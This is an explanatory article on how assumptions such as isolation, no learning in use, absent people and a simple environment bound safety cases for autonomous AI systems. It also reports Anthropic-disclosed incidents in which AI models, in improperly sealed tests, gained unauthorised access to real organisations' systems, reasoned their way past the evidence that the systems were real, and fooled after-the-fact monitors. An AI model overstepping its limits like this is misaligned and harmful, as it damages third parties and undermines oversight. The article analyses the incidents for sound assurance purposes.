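# Assumptions that bound safety cases for autonomous AI systems

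## Safety cases and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades. Engineers now also write them for autonomous systems, meaning systems that can take decisions "free from direct human control" (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*).

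Nobody can show that a machine is safe for every use everywhere, so the writer of a safety case fixes its scope (the systems, conditions, life phases and hazards it covers) and, within that scope, makes assumptions, which are statements taken as true without proof. Four assumptions recur for autonomous AI systems: the system works in isolation, it does not learn in use, people are absent or at a known distance, and the environment is simple enough to describe. If all four hold, the remaining engineering problem is fairly ordinary, but without them some parts of it have no accepted solution.

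### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

The organisation responsible for the system writes the safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this organisation the dutyholder, and according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the dutyholder both writes and owns the case. Inspectors then judge whether the case is adequate, using a guide that ONR wrote to replace two more complicated ones.

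In other fields, the judge may be someone else. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), a vocabulary standard, uses the term "approval authority" for whoever must approve the system. This is often the buyer when one firm builds something for another, and it may be a government body in a regulated industry. If a single developer makes a product and sells it off the shelf, the buyer may reasonably ask how independent the approver was.

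A safety case is mainly for the dutyholder rather than the judge. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide that has since been replaced, states that the primary purpose of a safety case is to give the dutyholder the information it needs to manage the facility safely, and includes the people who run and maintain the plant among its users. So if the case assumes that a door stays shut, the person who works beside the door has to know.

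### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement in a safety case that needs the support of argument or evidence. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' body, gives a worked example about an industrial press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. The argument for this claim goes through the press's hazards, such as the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. Two narrower claims address that hazard: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the claim about the cage. The claim about tampering needs further argument before any single document could settle it.

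The argument is the reasoning that connects these layers. If the writer leaves out the middle layers, the reader gets a report about a cage and a conclusion about a whole press, but no explanation of why the cage should be enough.

Assumptions are part of how standards define assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety and security cases. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines an assurance argument as an artefact that "links tangible evidence and assumptions to provide a convincing and valid argument" of a claim under a given context. An older standard in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, lists "explicit assumptions" alongside evidence among the contents of an assurance case.

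The 2025 definitions also distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if the truth of all its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An assurance case has to be sound, so an argument that rests on a false assumption does not meet the standard's definition, even if its reasoning is valid. Real cases are seldom valid in this sense, since SCSC describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it.

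ISO/IEC/IEEE define a "dangerous condition" as a state of the system that results in harm in combination with some states of the environment. For example, a robot arm that swings wildly injures someone only if someone stands within reach. If the writer of a safety case assumes that nobody does, the assumption excludes the states of the environment in which the swing would cause an injury, but it doesn't change how the arm moves.

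### Assumption, context, justification and restriction on use

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety argument as a diagram. Claims go in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, and descriptions of the reasoning in parallelograms. Assumptions go in ovals marked A, and justifications, which explain why a claim or a step is reasonable, go in ovals marked J. Context has its own symbol and identifies what the words refer to, such as a particular press, plant or list of hazards.

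In GSN an assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the notation provides no way to support it with evidence. A writer who has evidence should redraw the statement as a claim. An assumption also applies to the whole argument below the point where the writer attaches it, without being repeated, whereas a justification applies only to the element beside it. One assumption near the top of a large diagram can therefore apply to hundreds of boxes on later pages, and readers of those pages may never see it.

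Core GSN has no symbol for a restriction on use, or prerequisite, which is something an operator must make true before or while the system runs. In ordinary prose, it is easy to miss the difference between a restriction and an assumption. For example, the statement that no one is in a robot arm's closed test room could be an assumption or a condition the operator must enforce.

| Role | How the sentence might read | What stands behind it |
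|---|---|---|
| Assumption | No one is in the room while the arm moves. | Nothing in the safety case |
| Context | "Unattended running" means running while no one is in the room. | A choice of words |
| Justification | The analysis leaves out crushing injuries because no one is in the room. | An assumption or claim made elsewhere |
| Restriction on use | The operator must not start the arm until no one is in the room. | Something the operator does every time |
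| Claim | No one is in the room while the arm moves, because opening the door cuts the power. | Test records for the door switch |

The context row cannot be false because it only fixes a meaning, but an operator can easily run the arm in a way that doesn't fit the definition. To enforce the restriction, somebody has to search the room, hold the key and keep colleagues from entering, even briefly. Nuclear sites turn such restrictions into operating rules, and ONR's guide on limits and conditions directs inspectors to check how these rules reflect the assumptions and requirements of the safety case. This practice is sensible in any field, since many assumptions about a workplace depend on a person to keep them true, and therefore on the instructions that person received.

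Writers do confuse these roles. *Other O1.1 Assumptions*, part of a published safety case for a hypothetical robot, lists a real assumption (that the hazards of the environment are known) alongside exclusions from scope and a remark that maintenance should have its own safety case. In a subtler example from SCSC, a writer claims a failure rate below one in a million per year and attaches, as context, the statement that the system has no common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. That statement could be false, and the claimed failure rate depends on it, so it belongs in an oval marked A. Standards also use the labels differently. The part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* on assurance cases puts both scope and assumptions under "context".

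### The medical imaging example

The fictitious hospital system in Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, is a good example of what assumptions contribute to a safety case. They wrote the paper for a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which later issued its own guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

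In the example, a patient's records call for a diagnosis from an image. A scanner takes the image, conventional software prepares it, and a neural network returns one of three answers: take another image, start treatment, or all clear. The treatment has unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, so the network has no safe default answer. Asking for another image wastes resources and causes worry if the patient is healthy, and delays treatment if the patient needs it. Still, three possible answers and three possible truths allow only six kinds of error, and an analyst can write down the harm from each.

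The safety case assumes that the system does not learn in use. Under this assumption, the network stays fixed once its developers have trained, tested and validated it, and it always gives the same diagnosis for the same image. The writer does not have to argue about networks that do not exist yet, because the network that the testers examined is the one that diagnoses patients. The developers may still gather observations from use and train an improved version on them.

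The assumption that images come only from defined scanners suited to the task is a strong form of the assumption that the environment is simple. The writer of the safety case then has to compare the statistical distribution of the images used in development with that of the images that arrive in operation, rather than describe everything that might appear in front of a camera. Alexander and colleagues place this comparison among the problems that engineers are close to solving, but add that nobody has yet settled how to do it well enough for safety-critical use. Developers of an autonomous car cannot restrict its inputs to an approved list, so they have to describe the conditions it may meet in an operational domain model. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a complete description of the context could prove intractable in a complex open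 world.

The paper does not state the other two assumptions. Its diagram shows a single path from scanner to patient record, which suggests that the network exchanges data with nothing else. This isolation removes the behaviour of other systems from the argument. Alexander and colleagues illustrate the risk of such behaviour with an example from driving. Cars from rival manufacturers, each safe on its own, could create dangerous situations when they share a road, and the three engineers are not sure that anyone can solve this. They also note a weak point in the imaging system's isolation, which is that the software that prepares the images offers a way to subvert the network.

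When a system operates away from people, its safety case usually doesn't need to address collisions or crushing. However, distance does little to reduce the risk from a system that causes harm through its decisions. The diagnostic network moves no machinery, but every diagnosis affects a patient, and the worst single error is an unnecessary death.

Alexander and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistically simple. But they argue that if engineers cannot show that even this system is safe, there may be little chance of doing so for autonomous cars or robot surgeons.

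### Why autonomy makes assumptions weigh more

Safety cases for conventional machines rest on assumptions too, but many of these can fail without much harm because a person is there to notice. Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and forgets to check whether the new model is on the list. A radiologist opening the first image would probably see that it looked odd and call somebody. The network returns one of its three answers. Whether that answer is a request for another image or the all-clear, nobody learns that the safety case no longer applies.

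The writer of a safety case also cannot count on the network to handle an unusual image as a person would. Alexander and colleagues point to adversarial examples, in which a small change to an input that would not sway a human produces a large change in the output. They take this as evidence that machine learning generalizes differently from people. Ordinary safety cases rely a good deal on an operator's common sense without recording it, so when a system has no operator, the writer has to find a substitute for that common sense.

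Putting a person back into the process also adds assumptions. A writer may claim that the imaging system only advises and that a doctor decides. Alexander and colleagues observe that this holds only if the doctor has an independent way to check the advice, and if investigations don't automatically condemn a doctor who went against the system in a case that ended badly. They add that people may grow to trust the system too much and stop cross-checking it. The claim that a doctor checks every diagnosis could therefore be true at first but no longer hold two years later, even if nobody has changed a document.

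Hawkins and colleagues deal with the missing operator by splitting the top claim of their template in two. The safety case has to show that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains so outside that context, whether a human has taken over or the system has left it unplanned. They also ask for a separate argument that the description of the operating context is good enough to rely on. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, in an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, propose linking the safety case to the system's own software so that the system can monitor key assumptions while it runs. This can only work for assumptions that somebody has written down and that the system can measure.

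## How an assumption limits what a safety case proves

Suppose the safety case for a robot arm concludes that the arm is safe to run, but the argument relies on the assumption that no one is in the room. The argument then supports only the conclusion that the arm is safe to run if no one is in the room. Leaving that condition out of the top claim doesn't remove it. To remove it, someone has to show separately that the room is empty.

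If a person does walk in, the arm might still be safe, for example because it is too weak to hurt anyone. Inferring "not safe" from "safe if A" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. But the operator has lost the reason for believing that the arm is safe, and may have no analysis to replace it, because the assumption was made so that nobody had to analyse how the arm behaves near people.

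### The risk when an assumption may be false

Let A stand for the statement that the assumption is true. Harm can occur with A true or with A false, but not both, so the two probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this turns the sum into:

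P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case that assumes A supplies only P(harm | A). Say that this is 0.0001 a year, that the assumption has a 0.01 chance of being false, and that the yearly chance of harm is 0.1 if it is false. Then:

P(harm) = 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000099 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

The total risk is eleven times the figure in the safety case, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. Further work on the arm would therefore achieve little. Halving the risk for an empty room would reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving the chance that someone is in the room would reduce it by about 45%.

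Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to reports about global catastrophes, with A standing for the soundness of a report's whole argument. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening given a flaw, the probability comes to just over one in a million. One in a thousand may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all came under the scrutiny that the top journals get, and a paper can be wrong without anybody retracting it. (Biomedical papers are not safety cases, so this is a rough guide at best.)

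When an argument claims that a risk is tiny, a mistake in the argument could mean that the true risk is much higher, but at most slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that, for probabilities in general, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true figure is lower. They add that correcting for possible mistakes matters little for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

Regulators accept some extremely low figures for the probability of catastrophic failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that a system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to work, such as a flight. If assessors are 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the true figure is no worse than one in a thousand, they can defend a bound of about one in a hundred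 thousand, which is ten thousand times the figure claimed. Supporting an even lower figure with the same confidence would hardly change that bound.

Limiting the harm when the claim is wrong helps more. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand per flight. Strigini recommends "backup claims", which give a weaker limit that holds even if the main claim fails. If a backup claim of one in ten thousand were certain to hold for the bad models, the passenger's risk would drop to about one in a hundred thousand. For the robot arm, a guard (a simpler, separate device that stops it) might support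 such a claim. If the guard cut the yearly chance of harm in an occupied room from 0.1 to 0.01, the total risk would fall from 0.0011 to 0.0002.

### Four assumptions at 99% each

Suppose a safety case makes the four usual assumptions (isolation, no learning in use, no people nearby, a simple environment) and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 4%. This limit holds whether or not the assumptions are independent, because adding the chances counts cases where several are false more than once. If the assumptions are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

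The assumptions are probably not independent, though. A maintenance crew that brings in a laptop and a trolley could put people near the system, connect it to a network and change its surroundings in one visit. If assumptions fail together like this, the chance that at least one is false is lower than 3.9% and could be as low as 1%. But several are then more likely to be false at once, which could well be more dangerous than a single false assumption.

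The more claims a safety case depends on, the more confidence it needs in each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument that an AI system cannot give cyberattackers significant help. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true, so being 95% confident in the whole part required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in a judgement about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

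Engineers call the addition the "sum of doubts" method and the multiplication the "product" method. Bloomfield and Rushby used to propose both for whole arguments, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends either for general use. Both methods always give a very low figure for the top claim, and they take little account of how the argument works. For example, testing and code analysis may support the same claim in different ways, so having both should raise confidence. This criticism hardly applies to the four assumptions, because they don't support each other and the safety case needs all of them.

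### A bound for the worst case

The examples above all needed a figure for the harm when the assumption is false, which is usually the hardest number to get. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives a bound that does not require this figure.

They consider a system with some unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a safety function fails when it is called on. An expert states a single belief: the pfd is at most p, with doubt x. So there is a probability of 1 − x that the pfd lies somewhere between 0 and p, and a probability of x that it lies somewhere between p and 1. The expert won't go into more detail. The most pessimistic reading puts the pfd as high as it can go in each range, which means exactly p in the lower range and exactly 1 (the system always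 fails) in the upper one. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most:

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = p + x − px

If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in ten thousand demands, then p = 0.0001 and x = 0.01, and the bound is 0.0001 + 0.01 − 0.000001 = 0.010099. The expert can therefore guarantee only that the system fails at most about once in a hundred demands. The bound comes from the earlier risk formula, where A is "the pfd is at most p" and harm is certain if A is false.

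The problem arose during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was a pfd no worse than 0.0001, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted 0.001, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, people seemed at one stage to reason that they were fairly confident of 0.0001, so 0.001 was cautious enough to treat as true. Under the bound, an expert has to be 99.91% sure of 0.0001 to guarantee 0.001, and it was never clear how sure the Sizewell experts were.

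Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, and they show that a record of failure-free operation lowers it quickly. Few real systems fail on every demand just because an assumption about them was wrong. Still, p and x are interchangeable in the formula, so an engineer who reduces p to one in a million but leaves x at 1% can't guarantee anything better than 1%.

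### Defeaters and residual doubts

Someone has to notice that an assumption is doubtful before anyone can quantify the doubt. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, include a procedure for this in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging safety cases. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, requires an argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

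A defeater is a reason some part of the argument might be wrong. The reviewer adds it to the diagram of the argument, pointing to the statement it challenges. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems, distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a safety case assumes that no one is in the room while the arm moves, "A cleaner comes in at six every evening" would be a rebutting defeater, and "The only survey of who uses the room was done before the printer was put there" would be an undercutting one.

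Once the reviewer attaches a defeater, the assumption counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developers then have to investigate. If they can refute the defeater, for example by showing that the cleaner's key stopped working a year ago, the argument stands as before. They can keep a record of the exchange, since the next reviewer may well raise the same objection.

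If the defeater is right, Bloomfield and Rushby call it sustained, and the developers have to change the argument or the system. They might fit a door switch that cuts the power, which would turn the assumption into a claim. A sustained defeater normally leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false, just as a visitor in the room doesn't prove the arm unsafe. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which is the negation of the claim.

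Reviewers should also look for assumptions that the writer hasn't marked. A writer may argue, for instance, that a system is safe because it is safe with respect to each of nine hazards. That argument holds only if there is no tenth hazard. Assurance 2.0 requires the writer to state this condition as a "side-claim" and either support it or leave it as an explicit assumption. A reviewer can challenge it by naming a tenth hazard, and the system's environment is a good place to look for one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that working out what to assume about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort.

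Some defeaters are right but too minor to act on. The developers may accept these as residual doubts, provided they can show that the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst consequence, stays below a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by severity:

| Level | Meaning | What the developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | Remove or reduce it |
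| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many could exceed it | Keep count (ten may be acceptable, a hundred not) |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | Accept the group |
| Negligible | Many similar, trivial doubts stay below it together | Accept them |

The assumption in the first example has a 0.01 chance of being false and a 0.1 yearly chance of harm if it is, so it adds a yearly risk of 0.001. If the threshold were 0.0001, this doubt would be too large to accept as residual.

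Who raises the defeaters also matters. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write a case for their own system tend to reason towards the answer they want, and propose three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who had no part in the case, and by outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong leaning towards confirming that the system was safe.

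Language models can help find defeaters. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in the report of a real project. Their lists overlapped widely, and both included assumptions about hardware and environment. Both missed the defeater he considered key, though they identified the general class it belonged to. Current models might do better. Bloomfield also worried that a reviewer could be overwhelmed by plausible defeaters and stop thinking about which ones matter.

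### Formal proofs have conditions too

Even a mathematical proof holds only under its assumptions. Suppose engineers prove, with a computer checking every step, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). This is much stronger than a test result, because testers could never try all those inputs. But the proof does not cover an input one byte over the limit, or a run with several threads at once.

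A developer can enforce the size limit by making the program reject longer inputs, which turns an assumption about the inputs into a property of the software. Other conditions lie outside the theorem. Rushby lists several on his overview page at SRI: the formal model must match the real program, the specification must capture what people need, the version in use must be the verified one, and the proof tools must be sound.

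People have to trust even the proof checker. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, recommends comparing independent kernels, the small programs that check each step, because a disagreement can expose a hidden bug. Matching a specification to its purpose also takes human effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that in a project using Anthropic's AI model, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to check that the theorem means what its writer intended.

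The two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much can go wrong outside the software. Boeing had added a system called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain manoeuvres. By Rushby's account, MCAS originally needed signals from both an accelerometer and a sensor of the wing's angle to the airflow before it would start. Boeing later dropped the accelerometer condition, so a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off in routine flight. As far as Rushby knows, the software met its requirements, so a proof of this would have succeeded without preventing the crashes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) finds that failures across modern aircraft likewise trace back to wrong or missing requirements, and none to software that departed from its specification.

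They still rate a proof above statistical testing, provided someone has addressed the doubts about its assumptions. A perfect proof reduces P(harm | A) to zero in the risk formula, but the other term, with the earlier figures, leaves a risk of 0.001 a year.

### If P(A) is only a guess

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows P(A). Few people have measured how often visitors wander into a test room, and for a new kind of autonomous system there may be no records at all. A guess written as 0.01 can easily be mistaken for a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost after managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers were seriously worried about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold. Elaborate methods don't necessarily help. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway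 examined twelve published proposals for calculating confidence in an argument and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposers' own examples.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses at least repeatable. They had fifty instances of a small OpenAI model estimate, over several rounds, how likely various defeaters were to be right. Across ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is stable, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

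The complaint is fair, but leaving P(A) out doesn't resolve it. Anyone who takes 0.0001 a year as the risk of running the arm has set P(A) to 1, which is also a guess, and not a cautious one. It is easier to judge whether P(A) exceeds some minimum than to estimate its exact value. Suppose the operator can tolerate a risk of 0.0002 a year, and that harm has a yearly chance of 0.1 if someone is in the room. The formula then gives about one in a thousand as the largest acceptable chance that the assumption is false. Experts who couldn't say whether P(A) is 0.98 or 0.99 may still be able to say whether they would defend 0.999, and they probably wouldn't if staff prop the door open in summer.

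A sensitivity test, in which an analyst changes one guess at a time and watches the result, shows which assumption matters most. The figures here are invented for illustration:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Yearly chance of harm if it is false | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is isolated | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| It does not learn in use | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
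| People are absent | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The environment is simple enough to describe | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

The assumption about the environment is the most likely to be false, but the assumption about people carries five times as much risk. The assumption about people would lose first place only if one guess were wrong by a factor of five, or if two guesses were wrong in opposite directions by a little more than a factor of two each. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure where to spend money first, even if the figures are rough, but can't tell from the same table whether isolation or the environment should come next.

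Bloomfield and Rushby similarly use numbers to compare parts of an argument rather than to certify an overall figure. They ask developers to justify the probability they give each assumption, for instance from historical experience. Such experience is scarce, and Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Even with good records, a sensitivity test covers only the assumptions that somebody has listed. The only way to find an assumption that nobody noticed is to keep looking for defeaters.

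## Assuming the system is isolated

The word "isolated" can mean four things in a safety case. Each kind of isolation removes different hazards, and a system can be isolated in one sense but not the others. For example, a warehouse robot with no network connection may still meet another firm's robot in the aisle, or share a battery with the device that should stop it.

| What "isolated" means | Hazards it removes | How people enforce it | How they check it |
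|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction with other autonomous systems | Collisions, standoffs and feedback between machines that nobody tested together | Fences, dedicated tracks, reserved airspace | Survey who else operates there, and repeat the survey when a neighbour changes anything |
| No network path | Remote attacks, false data, unplanned updates | No radio or cable, one-way links, locked ports | List every input, then try to get in through each |
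| A test environment with no effect on the real world | Harm from anything the system does during the test | Blocked outgoing connections, imitation services, dummy equipment | Try to reach the outside from within before each run |
| Independence between the AI and its guard | A single fault that disables both | Separate sensors, power and software | Trace what each depends on, then cause faults on purpose |

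All four assumptions can lapse without any change to the AI. For example, a neighbour may buy a robot too, or an engineer may plug in a modem to make maintenance easier.

A system isolated from networks can still be attacked through its other inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that small images stuck to traffic signs can cause an image classifier to misread the signs, so someone with no access to a car's network can still attack it through the camera. A safety case therefore has to list sensors, memory sticks and maintenance laptops as inputs, as well as cables and radios. Isolation also prevents anyone from stopping the system remotely or sending it an urgent correction. The assumption is false for general-purpose AI agents, because people deliberately connect them to email and the web.

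### A sealed test with an open connection

Developers run risky tests of AI models in sealed environments so that nothing a model does can affect anyone outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its test environments had not been sealed. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth and examined the models' behaviour more closely.

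In each exercise, a version of the company's model Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside partner had built the exercises. The models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The test's safety depended heavily on the false assumption that it could not affect the real world. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, which is standard in such tests and reasonable if the environment is sealed. Because the connection was open, little except the models' own judgement prevented them from affecting real systems.

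The models made that judgement poorly, though they had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target.

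In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed. Anthropic's newer account attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

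A sentence in a prompt can't enforce isolation. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the mistake in seconds. Checking afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have had internet access, but missed a set of connected runs that included the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no further cases as serious as these.

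To argue that the test would have been safe even with the connection open, a safety case would need what Strigini's terms call a backup claim, for example that the model stops once it sees that its surroundings are real. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that they were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, but even the lower one is far too high to support a useful backup claim.

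Anthropic notified the affected organisations and signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. It also hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. Sealing the environment can't prevent every such incident, because some tests require internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. A safety case for that test could not have assumed isolation and would have had to argue from the model's behaviour or from safeguards that restrained it.

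### Guards around an AI that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the AI with guards, so that the safety case can make "few or no assumptions" about the AI itself. They prefer this approach because conventional safety arguments rely on a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

Suppose an AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is harmless as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The safety argument holds however badly the AI flies inside the block.

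In exchange, the safety case assumes that the guard can locate the aircraft, act early enough, override the AI's commands and do nothing dangerous itself. Engineers have established ways to support such claims when the guard is simple, conventional equipment. The safety case also assumes that the airspace is harmless, which may depend on keeping other aircraft out of it. The worked example below includes a similar guard, which protects a survey robot in a nuclear storage pond.

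A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because no fixed boundary separates safe positions from dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the car's AI into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to decide what to do. A conventional program can act as a guard by checking each planned action against the model. But if perception misses a pedestrian, the model omits the pedestrian, and the guard will let the car drive on.

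The guard could have its own simple sensors, as automatic emergency braking does, which would make it more independent but also cruder. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A crude guard may also brake hard for something harmless, which passengers will tolerate only occasionally.

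They suggest adding a layer between the AI and the simple guard. Suppose the main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard would detect an obstruction of unknown type and brake hard. A middle layer with its own AI could have changed lanes before that. The safety case credits the middle layer only with making emergency stops rarer, and still relies on the simple guard to prevent the accident. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system keeps the plant within safe limits so that the shutdown system has to act less often.

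If no simple guard is good enough, the developer can change the system's job. A shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists, so a conventional guard may be enough.

### How a shared part defeats the guard

Suppose the AI fails dangerously on one demand in ten thousand, and so does the guard. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a hundred million (0.0001 × 0.0001). Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. To see why, suppose that one in a hundred of the AI's failures has a cause that also disables the guard:

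P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, a hundred times higher than the first figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the guard more reliable in other respects would barely reduce it.

The simplest shared cause of failure is a shared sensor. If the AI and the guard use the same camera, mud on the lens blocks the view of both. Giving the guard its own camera helps with mud but not with fog. A radar or a floor switch might still work in fog.

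If two computers share a power supply, a drop in voltage can restart both at once. Engineers can often make this harmless by building a guard that needs power to hold the brakes off, so that a power failure applies them. This works well for a robot arm, but not for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

A shared software fault can be harder to notice, because two separate computers may look independent while running the same library. If that library mishandles a certain date, both fail on the same day. Engineers can look for shared causes by tracing every part of the guard to its supplier, power source and maintenance crew, then cutting the power or feeding in bad data to see what happens.

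These checks can reveal a shared cause but can't show that none remains. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence, since it would take about as much testing as demonstrating the tiny combined failure rate directly. Even designs with no part in common may fail together, because some situations are hard for all of them. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving Cruise car, and they doubt that any training data included such a case.

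Anthropic's incidents provide another example of a guard that shared the AI's mistake. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the transcripts, those that look for sabotage and recklessness by reading a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident. They had accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was a simulation. These monitors were separate programs, but they depended on the AI's account of the situation, much as a guard in a car might depend on the AI's model of the road. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

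### Systems that are safe one by one

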